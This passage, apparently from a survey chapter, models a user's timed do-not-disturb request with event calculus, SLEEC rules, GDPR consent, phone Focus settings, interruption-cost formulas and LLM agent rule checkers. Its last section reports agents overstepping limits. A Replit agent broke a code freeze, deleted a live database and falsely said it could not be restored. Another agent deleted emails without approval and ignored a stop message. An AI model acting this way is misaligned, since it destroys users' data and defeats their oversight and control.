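This works until the smoke alarm goes off at 14:05. The alarm can't lift the ban, because the assistant checks any "unless" condition at 13:00, when there is no smoke. Dana's "I'm free" at 14:30 can't lift it either, so the assistant stays silent until 15:00. If a separate rule requires a smoke warning within a minute, and the warning counts as an interruption, the checkers will report a conflict. ALMI's repair doesn't help here, because it would make the ban shorter than a minute, and Dana wants quiet until 15:00. An apology would also need its own rule, because "otherwise" can follow a required action but not a ban.

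ALMI's mealtime rule is a better model. The robot tells the user that it is time to eat, unless she is occupied with something it shouldn't interrupt, in which case it reminds her later. The trigger is the news, and the user's wish for peace is a condition. Using the notation of De Sanctis and colleagues, Dana's rule could be:

- IF a message is waiting THEN announce it
- UNLESS Dana wants quiet IN WHICH CASE hold it
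- UNLESS it is a smoke warning or a call she has allowed IN WHICH CASE announce it

Their enforcer runs the rules again whenever a condition changes, which gives the right results all afternoon:

| Time | Message | Dana wants quiet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:20 | Parcel notice | yes | hold |
| 13:50 | Daughter's call | yes | announce |
| 14:05 | Smoke warning | yes | announce |
| 14:16 | Parcel notice, still waiting | yes | hold |
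| 14:31 | Parcel notice, still waiting | no | announce |

The robot announces the parcel notice at 14:31 because the notice is still waiting when the condition changes. In the language of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the robot would have checked the condition once, at 13:20, so the designer would need another rule to announce held messages when the quiet period ends. In either language, the designer also has to apply the rule to each message separately, or a smoke warning could cause the robot to announce the parcel notice too.

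The rule depends on the condition "Dana wants quiet", but a SLEEC rule provides no way to determine whether that condition is true. Another part of the assistant has to store what she said at 13:00, set the condition to false at 15:00, and let Dana, but not her colleague, end the quiet period earlier. The event calculus could do all of this and pass the result to the rule as a measure. The designer also needs a condition for the calls Dana has allowed, and nobody could have filled it in before she mentioned her daughter at 13:40. Calinescu and colleagues list adapting to preferences that emerge only after deployment as an unsolved problem.

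## Withdrawal of consent in European data protection law

Dana allowed her daughter's calls without an end time, and she never took the permission back. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) has detailed rules for permissions like this when they concern personal data. It bans companies from using someone's data unless at least one of six grounds applies, and the first on the list is that person's consent. Consent lifts the ban and withdrawal restores it, which is the reverse of Dana's request for quiet, since that request creates a duty that ends when she releases the agent from it.

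The regulation applies to the company that runs Dana's assistant, though it does not deal with interruptions. Suppose the company wants to analyse heart-rate readings from her watch to guess when she is concentrating, so that the assistant can pick better moments to speak.

### What the law requires

Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes, by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The company must be able to prove that Dana consented. Readings that reveal something about her health also fall under Article 9, which bans the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent for a specified purpose.

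Article 7(3) covers withdrawal:

- Dana may withdraw her consent at any time.
- Her withdrawal does not make the company's earlier use of the data unlawful.
- The company must tell her about this right before she consents.
- Withdrawing must be as easy as consenting.

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) illustrate the last rule with a music festival. Customers agree to marketing with one click when they buy a ticket, but to withdraw they have to phone a call centre on a weekday between eight and five. The festival breaks the rule even though the call is free. The Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, treats easy withdrawal as part of what makes consent valid, so making withdrawal difficult may also invalidate the original consent.

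Two provisions cover emergencies. Article 6(1)(d) allows any use of data that is necessary to protect somebody's vital interests. For health data, Article 9(2)(c) also requires that the person whose data is used be physically or legally incapable of consenting. If Dana collapses, the company may send her readings to an ambulance crew, but if she is awake and refuses, this exception doesn't apply. The care robot ALMI's original rule treated an unconscious person like one who had refused, a confusion that Article 9(2)(c) avoids. Both provisions permit the company to act but don't require it to, so a duty to call the ambulance would have to come from another source.

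### One grant and one withdrawal

The event calculus can represent most of this. Let d be a kind of data and p a purpose:

- Initiates(Consent(Dana, d, p), Agreed(d, p), t)
- Terminates(Withdraw(Dana, d, p), Agreed(d, p), t)
- HoldsAt(Lawful(d, p), t) ← HoldsAt(Agreed(d, p), t) ∧ Valid(d, p)
- HoldsAt(Lawful(d, rescue), t) ← HoldsAt(VitalNeed(d), t) ∧ HoldsAt(Incapable(Dana), t)

Valid(d, p) means that Dana's consent was free, informed and so on. Assume for now that it is true. On another day, the program might derive the following:

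| Time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Dana consents to the use of her heart rate for timing interruptions | the ban lifts for that purpose |
| 09:30 | The company analyses her readings for that purpose | lawful |
| 10:00 | The company uses them to choose advertisements | unlawful |
| 11:00 | Dana withdraws her consent | the ban returns |
| 11:30 | The company analyses new readings to time interruptions | unlawful |
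| 12:00 | Dana collapses and the company sends her readings to an ambulance crew | lawful |

The log contains no consent to advertising, so the use at 10:00 is unlawful under negation as failure. This fits the law unusually well, because the company must prove consent. The use at 09:30 stays lawful after 11:00, as Article 7(3) requires.

These four rules are not enough to represent other parts of the law. Under Article 17(1)(b), the company must erase the readings "without undue delay" after a withdrawal if it has no other ground for keeping them. Withdrawal thus also creates an achievement obligation, and the designer has to turn "undue delay" into a specific length of time. Storage counts as a use of data under the GDPR, so without that limit the program would report the company for still holding the readings at 11:01.

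The Board also forbids a company to switch grounds silently. The company has to choose its ground for each purpose before it starts and tell Dana what the ground is, so the program needs to record that choice and check each use against it. If the program accepted any ground that applied, a company that lost her consent could carry on under another one. The ambulance case at 12:00 does not involve a switch, because rescue is a separate purpose with its own ground.

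Consent can also lapse without anybody withdrawing it. The regulation sets no maximum duration, but the Board says that consent stops being valid if the company's use of the data changes considerably. The log has no entry for such a change, so Agreed would remain true forever by inertia. The Board recommends asking again at intervals, so a designer could give each consent an expiry date, although the regulation doesn't require one.

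### Keeping a record of consent

To prove that Dana consented, a company needs to know when and how she did so and what it told her beforehand. Several research groups have built ontologies for this, which are vocabularies of things and relations that a program can reason with. *GConsent*, by Pandit, Debruyne and colleagues, addresses the need to show how a company obtained and used consent, and how the consent changed over time. Its ontology links each consent to a person, a purpose, a kind of data and a current status. Pandit's *Representing Activities associated with Processing of Personal Data and Consent* pairs it with a second ontology that describes activities both as planned and as carried out. An auditor could use the two together to compare what the company planned to do after a withdrawal with what it did.

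ODRL, a policy language that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardised in 2018, expresses permissions, prohibitions and duties, and can attach conditions to them. Dana's consent would be a permission to use her heart rate, on condition that the purpose is timing interruptions. The permission can have an end date. Her withdrawal at 11:00 is harder to represent because nobody knew about it at 09:00, so the company has to replace the policy. The fixed intervals in Kharraz and colleagues' timed logic have the same limitation.

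Borboni, Pedrazzi and Zanoletti, in *Normative-Aware Ontology for Assistive Robotics*, use consent records to control what a rehabilitation system does in a patient's home. In one example, a carer wants to run an exercise session that needs video. The program finds no record of consent to video and prohibits the session. They also mention PrOnto, an ontology that covers the GDPR's legal roles, grounds for using data and duties.

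Checking consent takes two kinds of reasoning. The ontology language OWL makes an open-world assumption, under which a missing fact might still be true, so an empty file doesn't establish that the patient hasn't consented. Borboni and colleagues therefore add a separate check that treats a missing record as a failure. They also rank the sources of rules in seven levels, with binding law at the top and the device's own rules, including those for safety while it is running, at the bottom. If a patient fell, a safety rule at the bottom could not lift a legal ban on video. To permit video in that case, a designer would have to enter the vital-interests exception as binding law too. The examples are illustrative and don't show how the system would perform with real patients.

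The European Commission has proposed machine-readable signals that would let people send consent decisions to websites automatically. The proposal is part of a package of amendments to EU digital law. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) welcomed the signals but feared that the member states would drop them. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had agreed their position on the package but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own.

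### Ending a permission or undoing its past

Suppose a court later finds that the company misled Dana at 09:00. Her consent was never valid, so the analysis at 09:30 was unlawful unless the company had another legal basis. The Data Privacy Vocabulary, from a W3C community group, has separate statuses for consent that the person withdrew and consent that an authority found invalid. Withdrawal works like abrogation, while a finding of invalidity works like annulment, which also undoes past effects.

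Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, represent both with two timelines. One orders the successive versions of the law, and the other gives the times at which the rules in each version apply. In their invented tax law, people who earned more than $100,000 in the previous year pay a top rate of 50%, until an amendment on 15 February cuts the rate to 30%. An employee with that income who files on 20 January pays 50%, and one who files after the amendment pays 30% on the same year's income. The two returns cover the same period, but a different version of the law applies to each.

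An abrogated rule stays in the system in a form that produces nothing new, and conclusions that it produced earlier can carry over to later versions. An annulled rule disappears, and so does whatever depended on it. Governatori and Rotolo show the difference with four rules about letters. With Dana's consent as a small law that she enacts, the letters could stand for these:

1. If the readings come from Dana's watch, the company may hold them.
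2. If it may hold the readings and she has turned on weekly reports, it may hold a stress profile made from them.
3. If it may hold the profile, it may mute her morning alerts.
4. If she has asked for quiet mornings, it may mute her morning alerts.

All the starting conditions are true. If the court's finding annuls Dana's consent (rule 1), the company loses its permission to hold the readings and the profile. It may still mute the alerts, because rule 4 supports that independently. Deriving these results requires extra rules that trace which conclusions came from the annulled rule. Governatori and Rotolo give a method for generating the extra rules.

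If rule 1 is only abrogated, all the conclusions can carry over. That is wrong for a withdrawal, because it would let the company keep Dana's readings indefinitely. The logic lets a designer mark a conclusion either as persistent or as true at one instant only. Permission to hold the readings should be marked as true at one instant only, so that it needs fresh support at every moment. After the withdrawal, it is still true that the company held the readings lawfully at 09:30, but the company no longer has permission to hold them.

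| Question | Asked at 10:30 | Asked after the withdrawal | Asked after the court's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the analysis at 09:30 lawful? | yes | yes | no |
| May the company analyse new readings? | yes | no | no |

Only the court's finding changes whether the earlier analysis counts as lawful. An ordinary event log is therefore enough to represent withdrawal, but invalid consent requires a second timeline if the program is to keep a record that the analysis once appeared lawful. That history matters in deciding whether an engineer who relied on the consent record at 09:30 was at fault.

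Governatori and Rotolo had argued in the first part of the same work that existing methods for revising a set of beliefs or rules could not model these changes. Rotolo (2010) partly retracted this in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, showing that under some restrictions such methods capture significant aspects of both kinds of change.

### Free, informed and able to decide

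The encoding left one input unexplained, which was Valid. Some of the conditions behind it, and those that the rules already handle, are much easier to compute than others:

| Condition | What a program can check |
|---|---|
| Dana consented earlier and hasn't withdrawn | the event log |
| Her consent covers this data and purpose | whether the labels match |
| A child is old enough to consent alone | a date of birth, if it is true |
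| Withdrawing is as easy as consenting | partly, by comparing the steps |
| She was informed | whether a notice appeared on her screen |
| She was free to refuse | partly, from the circumstances |
| She was able to decide | nothing in the log |

Under the GDPR, a child can consent alone for online services from 16, or from as young as 13 where national law allows it. A fixed age avoids the difficulty of judging each child's maturity, but the regulation sets no comparable threshold for an adult who is exhausted or confused.

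The European Data Protection Board presumes that consent isn't free if it is a non-negotiable part of a contract. A photo-editing app, for example, can't require users to let it collect their location data for advertising. The Board also doubts that employees can usually refuse their employer, but it makes an exception for an office where a film crew is coming, if staff who don't want to appear on camera get equivalent desks elsewhere and suffer no penalty. A designer could write this as a defeasible rule that an employee's consent is not free unless refusing has no bad consequences. Applying the rule requires evidence of those consequences, and the best evidence may be a manager's tone of voice.

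Singh (2022), who also co-wrote *Custard*, argues in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that AI researchers have neglected this problem. Singh writes that AI systems use consent "in a purely uninterpreted manner", with no way to represent it or reason about it. This accurately describes an input like Valid, but it goes too far as a claim about records, because GConsent already existed.

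Consent is difficult partly because it seems to be both a decision in someone's mind and an act of communication that gives another person new permissions. It is unclear how a private decision alone could change what others may do. But if only the communication counts, it is unclear why a mistake matters. Suppose Dana taps "agree" while trying to close the window. A distinction that Singh borrows from the legal philosopher Larry Alexander helps here. The company does wrong if it harms her by acting without her real consent, but it is culpable only if it acts without believing that she consented.

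Singh sorts nine criteria into three groups, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas:

- Objective: other people can observe the consent, and nobody coerced it.
- Subjective: the person's relevant beliefs are true and complete, and she is mentally fit, intends to consent and is paying attention.
- Practical: she meets legal criteria such as age, and the party asking neither dominates nor misleads her.

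Separate criteria are more useful than a single Boolean because a failed criterion shows what needs fixing. If Dana wasn't paying attention, the assistant can ask again later. If the company misled her, asking again won't help until it corrects what it told her. Courts usually judge consent after the event, as Singh points out, but an agent has to judge it before acting. In Singh's example, an agent about to post a picture of its user Alice with her friends has to make sure the friends agree.

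However, the paper is a research agenda and offers no formal definitions or tests for the nine criteria. Singh asks whether it is right to rely on consent from someone desperate, and leaves the question open. None of the nine criteria concerns time or withdrawal. Later work has addressed time more than the other issues. Calinescu and colleagues treat consent as a continuing process, and Borboni and colleagues check its scope and duration, but a record that passes their check could still come from a patient who was too frightened of losing her carer to refuse.

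### "Keep me to this even if I ask you to stop"

Suppose Dana knows she gives up on difficult work too easily. At 13:00 she says, "Don't interrupt me until three, and keep me to this even if I ask you to stop." At 14:30 she says, "I'm free."

Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, so they can't give consent that binds them for a month. If Dana's instruction were consent of this kind, her later wish would override it. But she asked for quiet, so the regulation doesn't apply. The event calculus can represent either outcome, so somebody has to choose. Her instruction at 13:00 could suspend, until 15:00, her power to release the assistant, or the designer could make that power permanent.

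Philosophers call such an arrangement a Ulysses contract. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The case for obeying the earlier order is strong because he gave it with a clear head, he predicted exactly how his judgement would fail, and obeying him later would have killed everyone on board.

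Some psychiatric patients want the same protection. A person with bipolar disorder may ask doctors, while well, to treat her during a future manic episode even if she refuses at the time. Tania Gergel and colleagues published a survey of people in Britain with the condition in 2021. About four in five of those who explained their views supported such directives, and most of the supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Because the episode ends, the patient can say afterwards whether she is glad the doctors followed her earlier request.

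Dementia is a harder case because people usually don't recover from it. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagines that years earlier she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she became demented, and argues that doctors should respect it. Dworkin defines autonomy as the ability to shape a life according to one's own values. He argues that Margo had this ability when she signed the document but has since lost it, so her being content now doesn't revoke her refusal.

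Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people who sign such documents often have little idea what the illness will be like. She added that many care less than Dworkin supposes about how their lives look as a whole, and that Margo has an interest in continuing to enjoy hers. Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) objected to a different step, arguing that many patients with Alzheimer's still *value* things and don't merely enjoy them. A patient who thinks it matters to help other people has convictions of her own, even if she needs someone else to work out how to act on them. If Jaworska is right, some later wishes have the kind of authority that Dworkin reserved for earlier ones.

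Another argument for following the later wish is that severe dementia may leave a different person, whom the earlier one had no right to bind. But a story by Derek Parfit shows that the same idea can support the earlier wish. A young Russian nobleman plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to, even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. If he is now a different man, he can't release her from the promise, because she made it to somebody else.

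Unlike Margo, Dana is as capable of deciding at 14:30 as she was at 13:00, so Dworkin's argument doesn't favour her earlier wish. She is more like Ulysses, because she predicted that she would ask. But his crew knew what the song did to people, whereas the assistant receives the same two words whether Dana is bored or has finished her work. She may also have learned something she couldn't have foreseen, such as that her daughter is ill. A person's later wish often rests on better information, which is a good reason to follow it when she is competent.

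English law takes this line for advance refusals of medical treatment. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person can withdraw one at any time while she has the capacity to do so. As a rule:

Terminates(Withdraw(x), Refusal(x), t) ← HoldsAt(Capable(x), t)

The rule is short because it moves almost the whole dispute into Capable, which no program can read from the log.

If Dana has asked for two hours of quiet, a designer could avoid the choice by adding a delay. Her first "I'm free" would start a five-minute wait, and the assistant would release her if she said it again afterwards. The wait might outlast a moment of boredom, and if she had really finished, she would lose only five minutes. A delay would not have helped Ulysses, who would have kept begging for as long as he could hear the song.

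## Do-not-disturb settings on phones: how urgency is approximated

Phone users can already get two hours of quiet by turning on Do Not Disturb. It is one of several "Focuses" on an iPhone, alongside those for work and sleep, and one of several "Modes" on Android. Each is a ready-made rule with exceptions, and the user fills in the details.

An iPhone user can start a Focus by hand or, according to Apple's *Set up a Focus on iPhone*, have it start at a set time, at a certain place or when a certain app is in use. Apple's *Turn a Focus on or off on iPod touch* lists "For 1 hour" and "Until I leave this location" among the quick choices for ending one, and Gadget Hacks also lists the end of a calendar event. "Until I leave this location" behaves like weak until, because the Focus stays on all weekend if Dana stays at home all weekend.

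Android's Do Not Disturb can run for a fixed time, such as two hours, or until the user turns it off, according to Google's *Limit interruptions with Modes & Do Not Disturb on Android*. If Dana chooses two hours at 13:00, it ends at 15:00, as she asked. On an iPhone she would need a schedule or a calendar event that ends at 15:00.

### One rule with five exceptions

While a Focus is on, the phone silences a notification unless an exception applies. In the event calculus, for any notification m:

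HoldsAt(Silenced(m), t) ← HoldsAt(Focus, t) ∧ ¬HoldsAt(Exempt(m), t)

This is the same form as the narrow reading of Dana's request, in which the alarm excuses only smoke warnings. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* and Apple's *Managing notifications*, m is exempt if any of these is true:

1. It comes from a person or app that the user has allowed for this Focus.
2. It is a second call from the same person within three minutes, and the user has allowed repeated calls.
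3. It comes from a contact for whom the user has turned on Emergency Bypass.
4. The app marked it Time Sensitive, and the user accepts such notifications during this Focus.
5. The app marked it Critical, and Apple has approved the app to do so.

Emergency Bypass is set for a contact rather than for a Focus, so it also works when the phone is on silent. Android has similar exceptions for people and apps, but its window for repeated calls is 15 minutes. Android also shows some critical notifications, such as system security warnings, whatever the user chooses.

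Apple sorts notifications other than calls and messages into four levels, and the top two are Time Sensitive and Critical. The lower two, for things like restaurant recommendations and sports scores, never break through a Focus by themselves. Developers can mark notifications as Time Sensitive themselves, according to Oracle's *Advanced Notification Options*. Apple tells them to do so only for something happening now or within an hour, and never for marketing. The first time an app uses the mark, the phone shows an explanation and lets the user refuse. Critical notifications also bypass the mute switch, so apps need Apple's approval to send them. Most come from public agencies or from apps for managing health or the home.

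Dana's afternoon would go like this on an iPhone:

| Time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | Dana turns on Do Not Disturb | the phone starts silencing notifications |
| 13:20 | A parcel notice arrives | silent, unless the app marks it Time Sensitive and Dana accepts that mark |
| 13:40 | Dana adds her daughter to the allowed people | her daughter's calls will ring |
| 14:05 | The smoke alarm sounds | the warning gets through if its app can send Critical notifications |
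| 14:15 | Someone clears the alarm | no change |
| 14:20 | The colleague says "go ahead" | no change |
| 14:30 | Dana turns off Do Not Disturb | notifications sound again |

The parcel is an awkward case because package delivery is one of Apple's own examples of a Time Sensitive notification. Even if the phone silences the alert, Dana can read the notification whenever she looks at the phone. An assistant that can only speak cannot leave her a message to read later.

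The daughter stays on the list until Dana removes her, so her permission carries over to the next quiet period, as it does by inertia in the event calculus. The phone has no record of who is allowed to turn do-not-disturb off. The colleague's words have no effect, but he could turn it off by picking up Dana's unlocked phone and tapping the right icon. Dana saying "I'm free" has no effect either. She has to turn the setting off by hand or ask Siri to do it.

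### What stands in for urgency

The five exceptions depend on who is calling, how often they call, or what the sender claims. A phone can check all of these easily, but none of them is the same as urgency, so each exception can let through calls or messages that aren't urgent and miss ones that are.

| Exception | What the phone checks | False alarm | Missed emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed people and apps | who is calling | Dana's daughter can't find the scissors | her daughter is stranded and borrows a stranger's phone |
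| Repeated calls | how often they call | a friend redials until somebody answers | a hospital calls twice, four minutes apart |
| Emergency Bypass | who is calling | Dana's father wants to chat | a neighbour finds him on the floor and calls from another phone |
| Time Sensitive | what the sender claims | the parcel | an airline moves Dana's flight to 17:00, and she has to leave now |
| Critical | what an approved sender claims | burnt toast sets off the smoke alarm | a medication reminder comes from an app without approval |

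In 2021, azazure asked in *How to use Do Not Disturb for only one person* how to let only their mother through on a second call, because a friend kept calling until they answered. The opposite problem came up in an Apple forum thread, *focus mode on iPhone*, where a reply explained that calls more than three minutes apart stay silent. Android's longer window would let the hospital's second call through, but also more calls from people like the friend.

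Apple's one-hour guideline can miss urgent notifications because it depends on when the event happens rather than when the user has to act. At 14:00 Dana's flight is three hours away, so under the guideline the airline shouldn't use the Time Sensitive mark, even though she may have to leave immediately to catch it.

Han's *I can't understand Apple's Critical Alert policy* describes the last case in the table. Apple refused to let Han's medication reminder app send Critical notifications, although Apple's own Health app uses them for the same purpose. Apple also refused an alarm clock app twice, according to its developers. Apple has good reason to be strict, because a sender loses nothing by calling a message urgent, and many apps would probably do so if they could. But Apple approves apps rather than individual messages, so approval can't stop an approved app from exaggerating.

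An iPhone can also show people who message Dana that she has silenced notifications. The sender's judgement of whether the matter can wait is usually more reliable than the phone's settings, and a sender who thinks it can't wait can call twice.

### Letting a model judge

On recent iPhones, the Reduce Interruptions Focus uses a language model to process the content of each notification and lets through those that may need immediate attention. Apple gives the example of a text about an early pickup from daycare. Users can add the same feature to any other Focus by turning on Intelligent Breakthrough & Silencing.

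Such a model could identify the flight change as urgent from its text, but it can't override the user's explicit choices. If Dana has silenced the school's app, a notice that her daughter is hurt will stay silent, no matter how clearly the school words it.

Apple's guide gives no figures for how often the model lets through something trivial or silences something urgent. TechRadar's *I've disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature* criticises a related feature as not ready, but that feature summarises notifications and doesn't decide which ones get through. Dana therefore has little basis for deciding whether to rely on the model instead of her own list.

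### Weighing delay against disturbance

A different approach dates from 1999, when Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, proposed comparing two costs. The first is the expected cost of interrupting, which depends on what the user is probably doing. If C(F) is the cost of an alert when the user is in state F, and p(F) is the probability of that state, then:

cost of interrupting = Σ C(F) × p(F)

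The second is the expected cost of waiting. Each message belongs to some class of urgency H, which loses R(H) for every minute of delay. If the user would otherwise see the message in D minutes, then:

cost of waiting = D × Σ R(H) × p(H)

The system should interrupt when waiting costs more. (The full version also averages over different possible values of D.)

Suppose Dana will check her messages at 15:00. There is an 80% chance that she is concentrating, in which case an alert does 12 points of harm, and a 20% chance that she is taking a break, in which case it does 2. The expected harm of interrupting her is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 points.

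Her daughter's school now sends a message that says "Please call us." There is a 20% chance that it is urgent and loses 0.9 points a minute, and an 80% chance that it is routine and loses 0.025. On average it loses 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.2 points a minute. Say that the parcel notice loses 0.02 and the smoke warning 100. The cost of waiting until 15:00 is then:

| Message arrives at | School | Parcel | Smoke |
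|---|---|---|---|
| 13:20 | 20: interrupt | 2: wait | 10,000: interrupt |
| 14:00 | 12: interrupt | 1.2: wait | 6,000: interrupt |
| 14:30 | 6: wait | 0.6: wait | 3,000: interrupt |
| 14:55 | 1: wait | 0.1: wait | 500: interrupt |

The answer for the school's message changes at 14:10, when 50 minutes remain. For the smoke warning, it changes only six seconds before 15:00. None of the phone's exceptions depends on how much of the quiet period is left, so the phone treats the school's message the same way at 13:20 and 14:55. To imitate the table with fixed exceptions, Dana would need a different cut-off time for each kind of message and would have to change them all whenever she chose a new end time.

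The method can also combine messages into one alert. At 13:20 a single parcel notice isn't worth interrupting Dana, but six together are worth 12 points. If the disruption from announcing all six is rated at 11 points, the system should announce them. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values can overestimate the benefit, because messages that arrive in sequence may be about the same thing.

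Dana might object that she said not to interrupt her, yet the system does so at 13:20 for a message that is probably routine. This method treats her instruction as, at most, evidence that interruptions are disruptive. It forbids nothing, so an interruption is never a breach and the assistant never owes an apology. A designer could keep the prohibition and add the comparison as a sixth exception to the phone's rule, with a threshold much higher than 10. At a threshold of 25, the school's message would have to wait even if it arrived at 13:00.

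### Where the numbers come from

Horvitz and colleagues used about 1,500 emails, sorted into high and low priority, to train a program to estimate urgency. The program used clues such as the sender, whether the message went only to the user, and phrases like "as soon as possible". These clues resemble the phone's exceptions, but each one only changes the estimated probability of urgency, so an urgent-sounding phrase isn't enough by itself to classify a message as urgent.

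In one test, a co-author scored the urgency of 200 emails by hand, and the program's estimates correlated with those scores at 0.9. That result is impressive, but the rater had helped design the system, and a test on one person's inbox is weak evidence of how well it would work for anyone else.

Designers still have to decide how much weight to give an interruption. *Time and Space* (2026) has a personal agent send a reminder near a deadline only if the benefit of acting outweighs the disruption, but it gives no value for either. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) treats one unit of a user's attention as worth three points on a 100-point scale of task success, and describes this figure as an illustration.

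### Waiting for a better moment

So far the assistant has had only two options, to interrupt now or wait until 15:00. Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, add a third, which is to wait for a natural break but interrupt anyway if none comes by a certain time. Let f(t) be the value lost after t minutes, c the cost of interrupting someone who is busy, and λ the rate at which busy people become free. If interrupting someone who is free costs nothing, the expected cost of waiting at most t minutes is:

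W(t) = (c + f(t))e^(−λt) + ∫₀ᵗ λe^(−λs) f(s) ds

The first part covers the case where the user is still busy at time t, and the second covers the case where a break comes sooner. Differentiating gives W′(t) = e^(−λt)(f′(t) − λc). Waiting a little longer is therefore better if the message is losing value more slowly than λc.

If Dana takes a break every 20 minutes on average, λ is 0.05 breaks a minute. With c at 12 points, λc is 0.6 points a minute. The school's message loses only 0.2 points a minute, so the assistant should wait for a break, even at 13:20. Now suppose a client needs an answer by 14:45, and the message loses 0.05 points a minute until 14:35 and 3 points a minute after that. The assistant should wait for a break until 14:35 and then interrupt, because waiting longer would lose about 24 points on average, twice as many as interrupting. After 14:45 there is no reason to interrupt.

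Achlioptas and Horvitz also give a short algorithm for finding the best waiting time, which assumes that a message loses value slowly at first. For a message that is urgent from the first second, such as a smoke alarm, the algorithm as printed can return "Wait forever". Their general analysis does include alerting the user immediately, so a programmer should check for that case before running the algorithm.

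Busy office workers may soon reach a break. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani analysed 4,803 busy periods among 113 people at Microsoft and found that they lasted 43 seconds on average. Each person had set rules for what counted as busy, based on the application in use and whether anyone was talking nearby. From a week of two people's email, the researchers also calculated that holding alerts for up to four minutes would have reduced the number arriving at busy moments from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. These results come from logs, and neither person had tried the delays. Dana asked for quiet until three, so even an alert held for a break before then would go against her instruction.

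### How much an interruption costs

*Attention hijacked* reports a recent experiment in which notifications appeared while 180 university students did a Stroop task, identifying the colour of letters that spelled the name of a different colour. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups, which saw phone-like, generic or blurred notifications. A cover story led one group to believe that the notifications were their own. A notification slowed the students down for about seven seconds, and the effect was larger when it seemed more relevant to them.

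The students received more than 100 notifications a day on average. Spread over 16 waking hours, that is about 12 in two hours, so at seven seconds each, Dana would lose less than a minute and a half. This seems to underestimate the total harm, because the experiment measured slower responses on a simple task, not the difficulty of returning to a complicated one. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* cites a finding that interruptions of just 2.8 seconds increased errors in a task with a fixed sequence of steps.

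The effect of relevance on distraction is a problem for both approaches. In Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel's formula, the cost of an alert depends on its form and on what the user is doing, but not on what the message is about. The phone's list of allowed people lets through the callers Dana cares about most, who may also distract her the most.

Evidence from daily life is less precise. *Children, Cell Phones, and Reading Comprehension* describes a study of 221 students who reported more inattention when their alerts were on than when they were off, though they knew which setting they were using. In a field study of office workers, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) found that about a quarter of email notifications led people to switch to their email immediately. When the workers turned notifications off for the second week, some checked their email less often, but others interrupted themselves to check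 it more often.

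## Language-model agents: standing instructions given in ordinary language

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent wasn't supposed to change anything without his permission. It then ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told him the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it by rolling the database back.

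Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating each app's development database from its live one, and promised a chat-only mode in which users could plan without the agent touching their code. Both changes restrict the agent through software settings instead of relying on it to follow a written instruction.

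A language model generates each reply from its context, which is the text it receives at that moment: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. If Dana's request is in that text at 13:20, the model will probably take it into account, but no axiom of inertia guarantees it. The freeze had probably not dropped out of the Replit agent's context, because the agent's own messages afterwards mentioned it. (They also said that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence.)

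Other models have also broken rules stated in their instructions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated shop where the agent's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal, the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to send it there.

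### When the instruction disappears

When a conversation approaches the maximum length of the context, many agents replace the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Unlike inertia, compaction keeps an instruction only if the summary includes it.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described a case in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, which by her account lost the instruction. The agent started deleting emails and carried on after she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she ran to its host computer and stopped it there.

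A partial loss could be just as bad for Dana. If the summary kept "Dana wants quiet" but dropped "until 15:00", the assistant might stay silent all evening. If the summary dropped her permission for her daughter's calls, those calls would stop getting through at some unpredictable point in the afternoon.

Even an intact deadline is useful only if the model compares it with the clock. In *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025), the models that failed always recommended acting, without checking whether there was still time. It is safer to store the request outside the model and have ordinary code check the time.

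### AgentSpec: a check before each action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small rule language for doing this. Their software intercepts each action that the agent proposes and checks it against the rules before it happens. A rule names a triggering event, a list of conditions that must all be true, and what to do if they are. Dana's request could be:

```
rule @quiet_until_three
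trigger
    Announce
check
    dana_wants_quiet
    !exempt_message
enforce
    invoke_action(hold_message)
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". AgentSpec has no "until" and no clock of its own, so a programmer has to put all the temporal reasoning in the condition dana_wants_quiet, which is a Python function. As with Dana's SLEEC rule, an event calculus program could supply the condition's value. AgentSpec checks the conditions afresh each time, so the ban resumes automatically after the smoke alarm.

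The last part of the rule needs some care, because most of AgentSpec's standard responses would be wrong for Dana:

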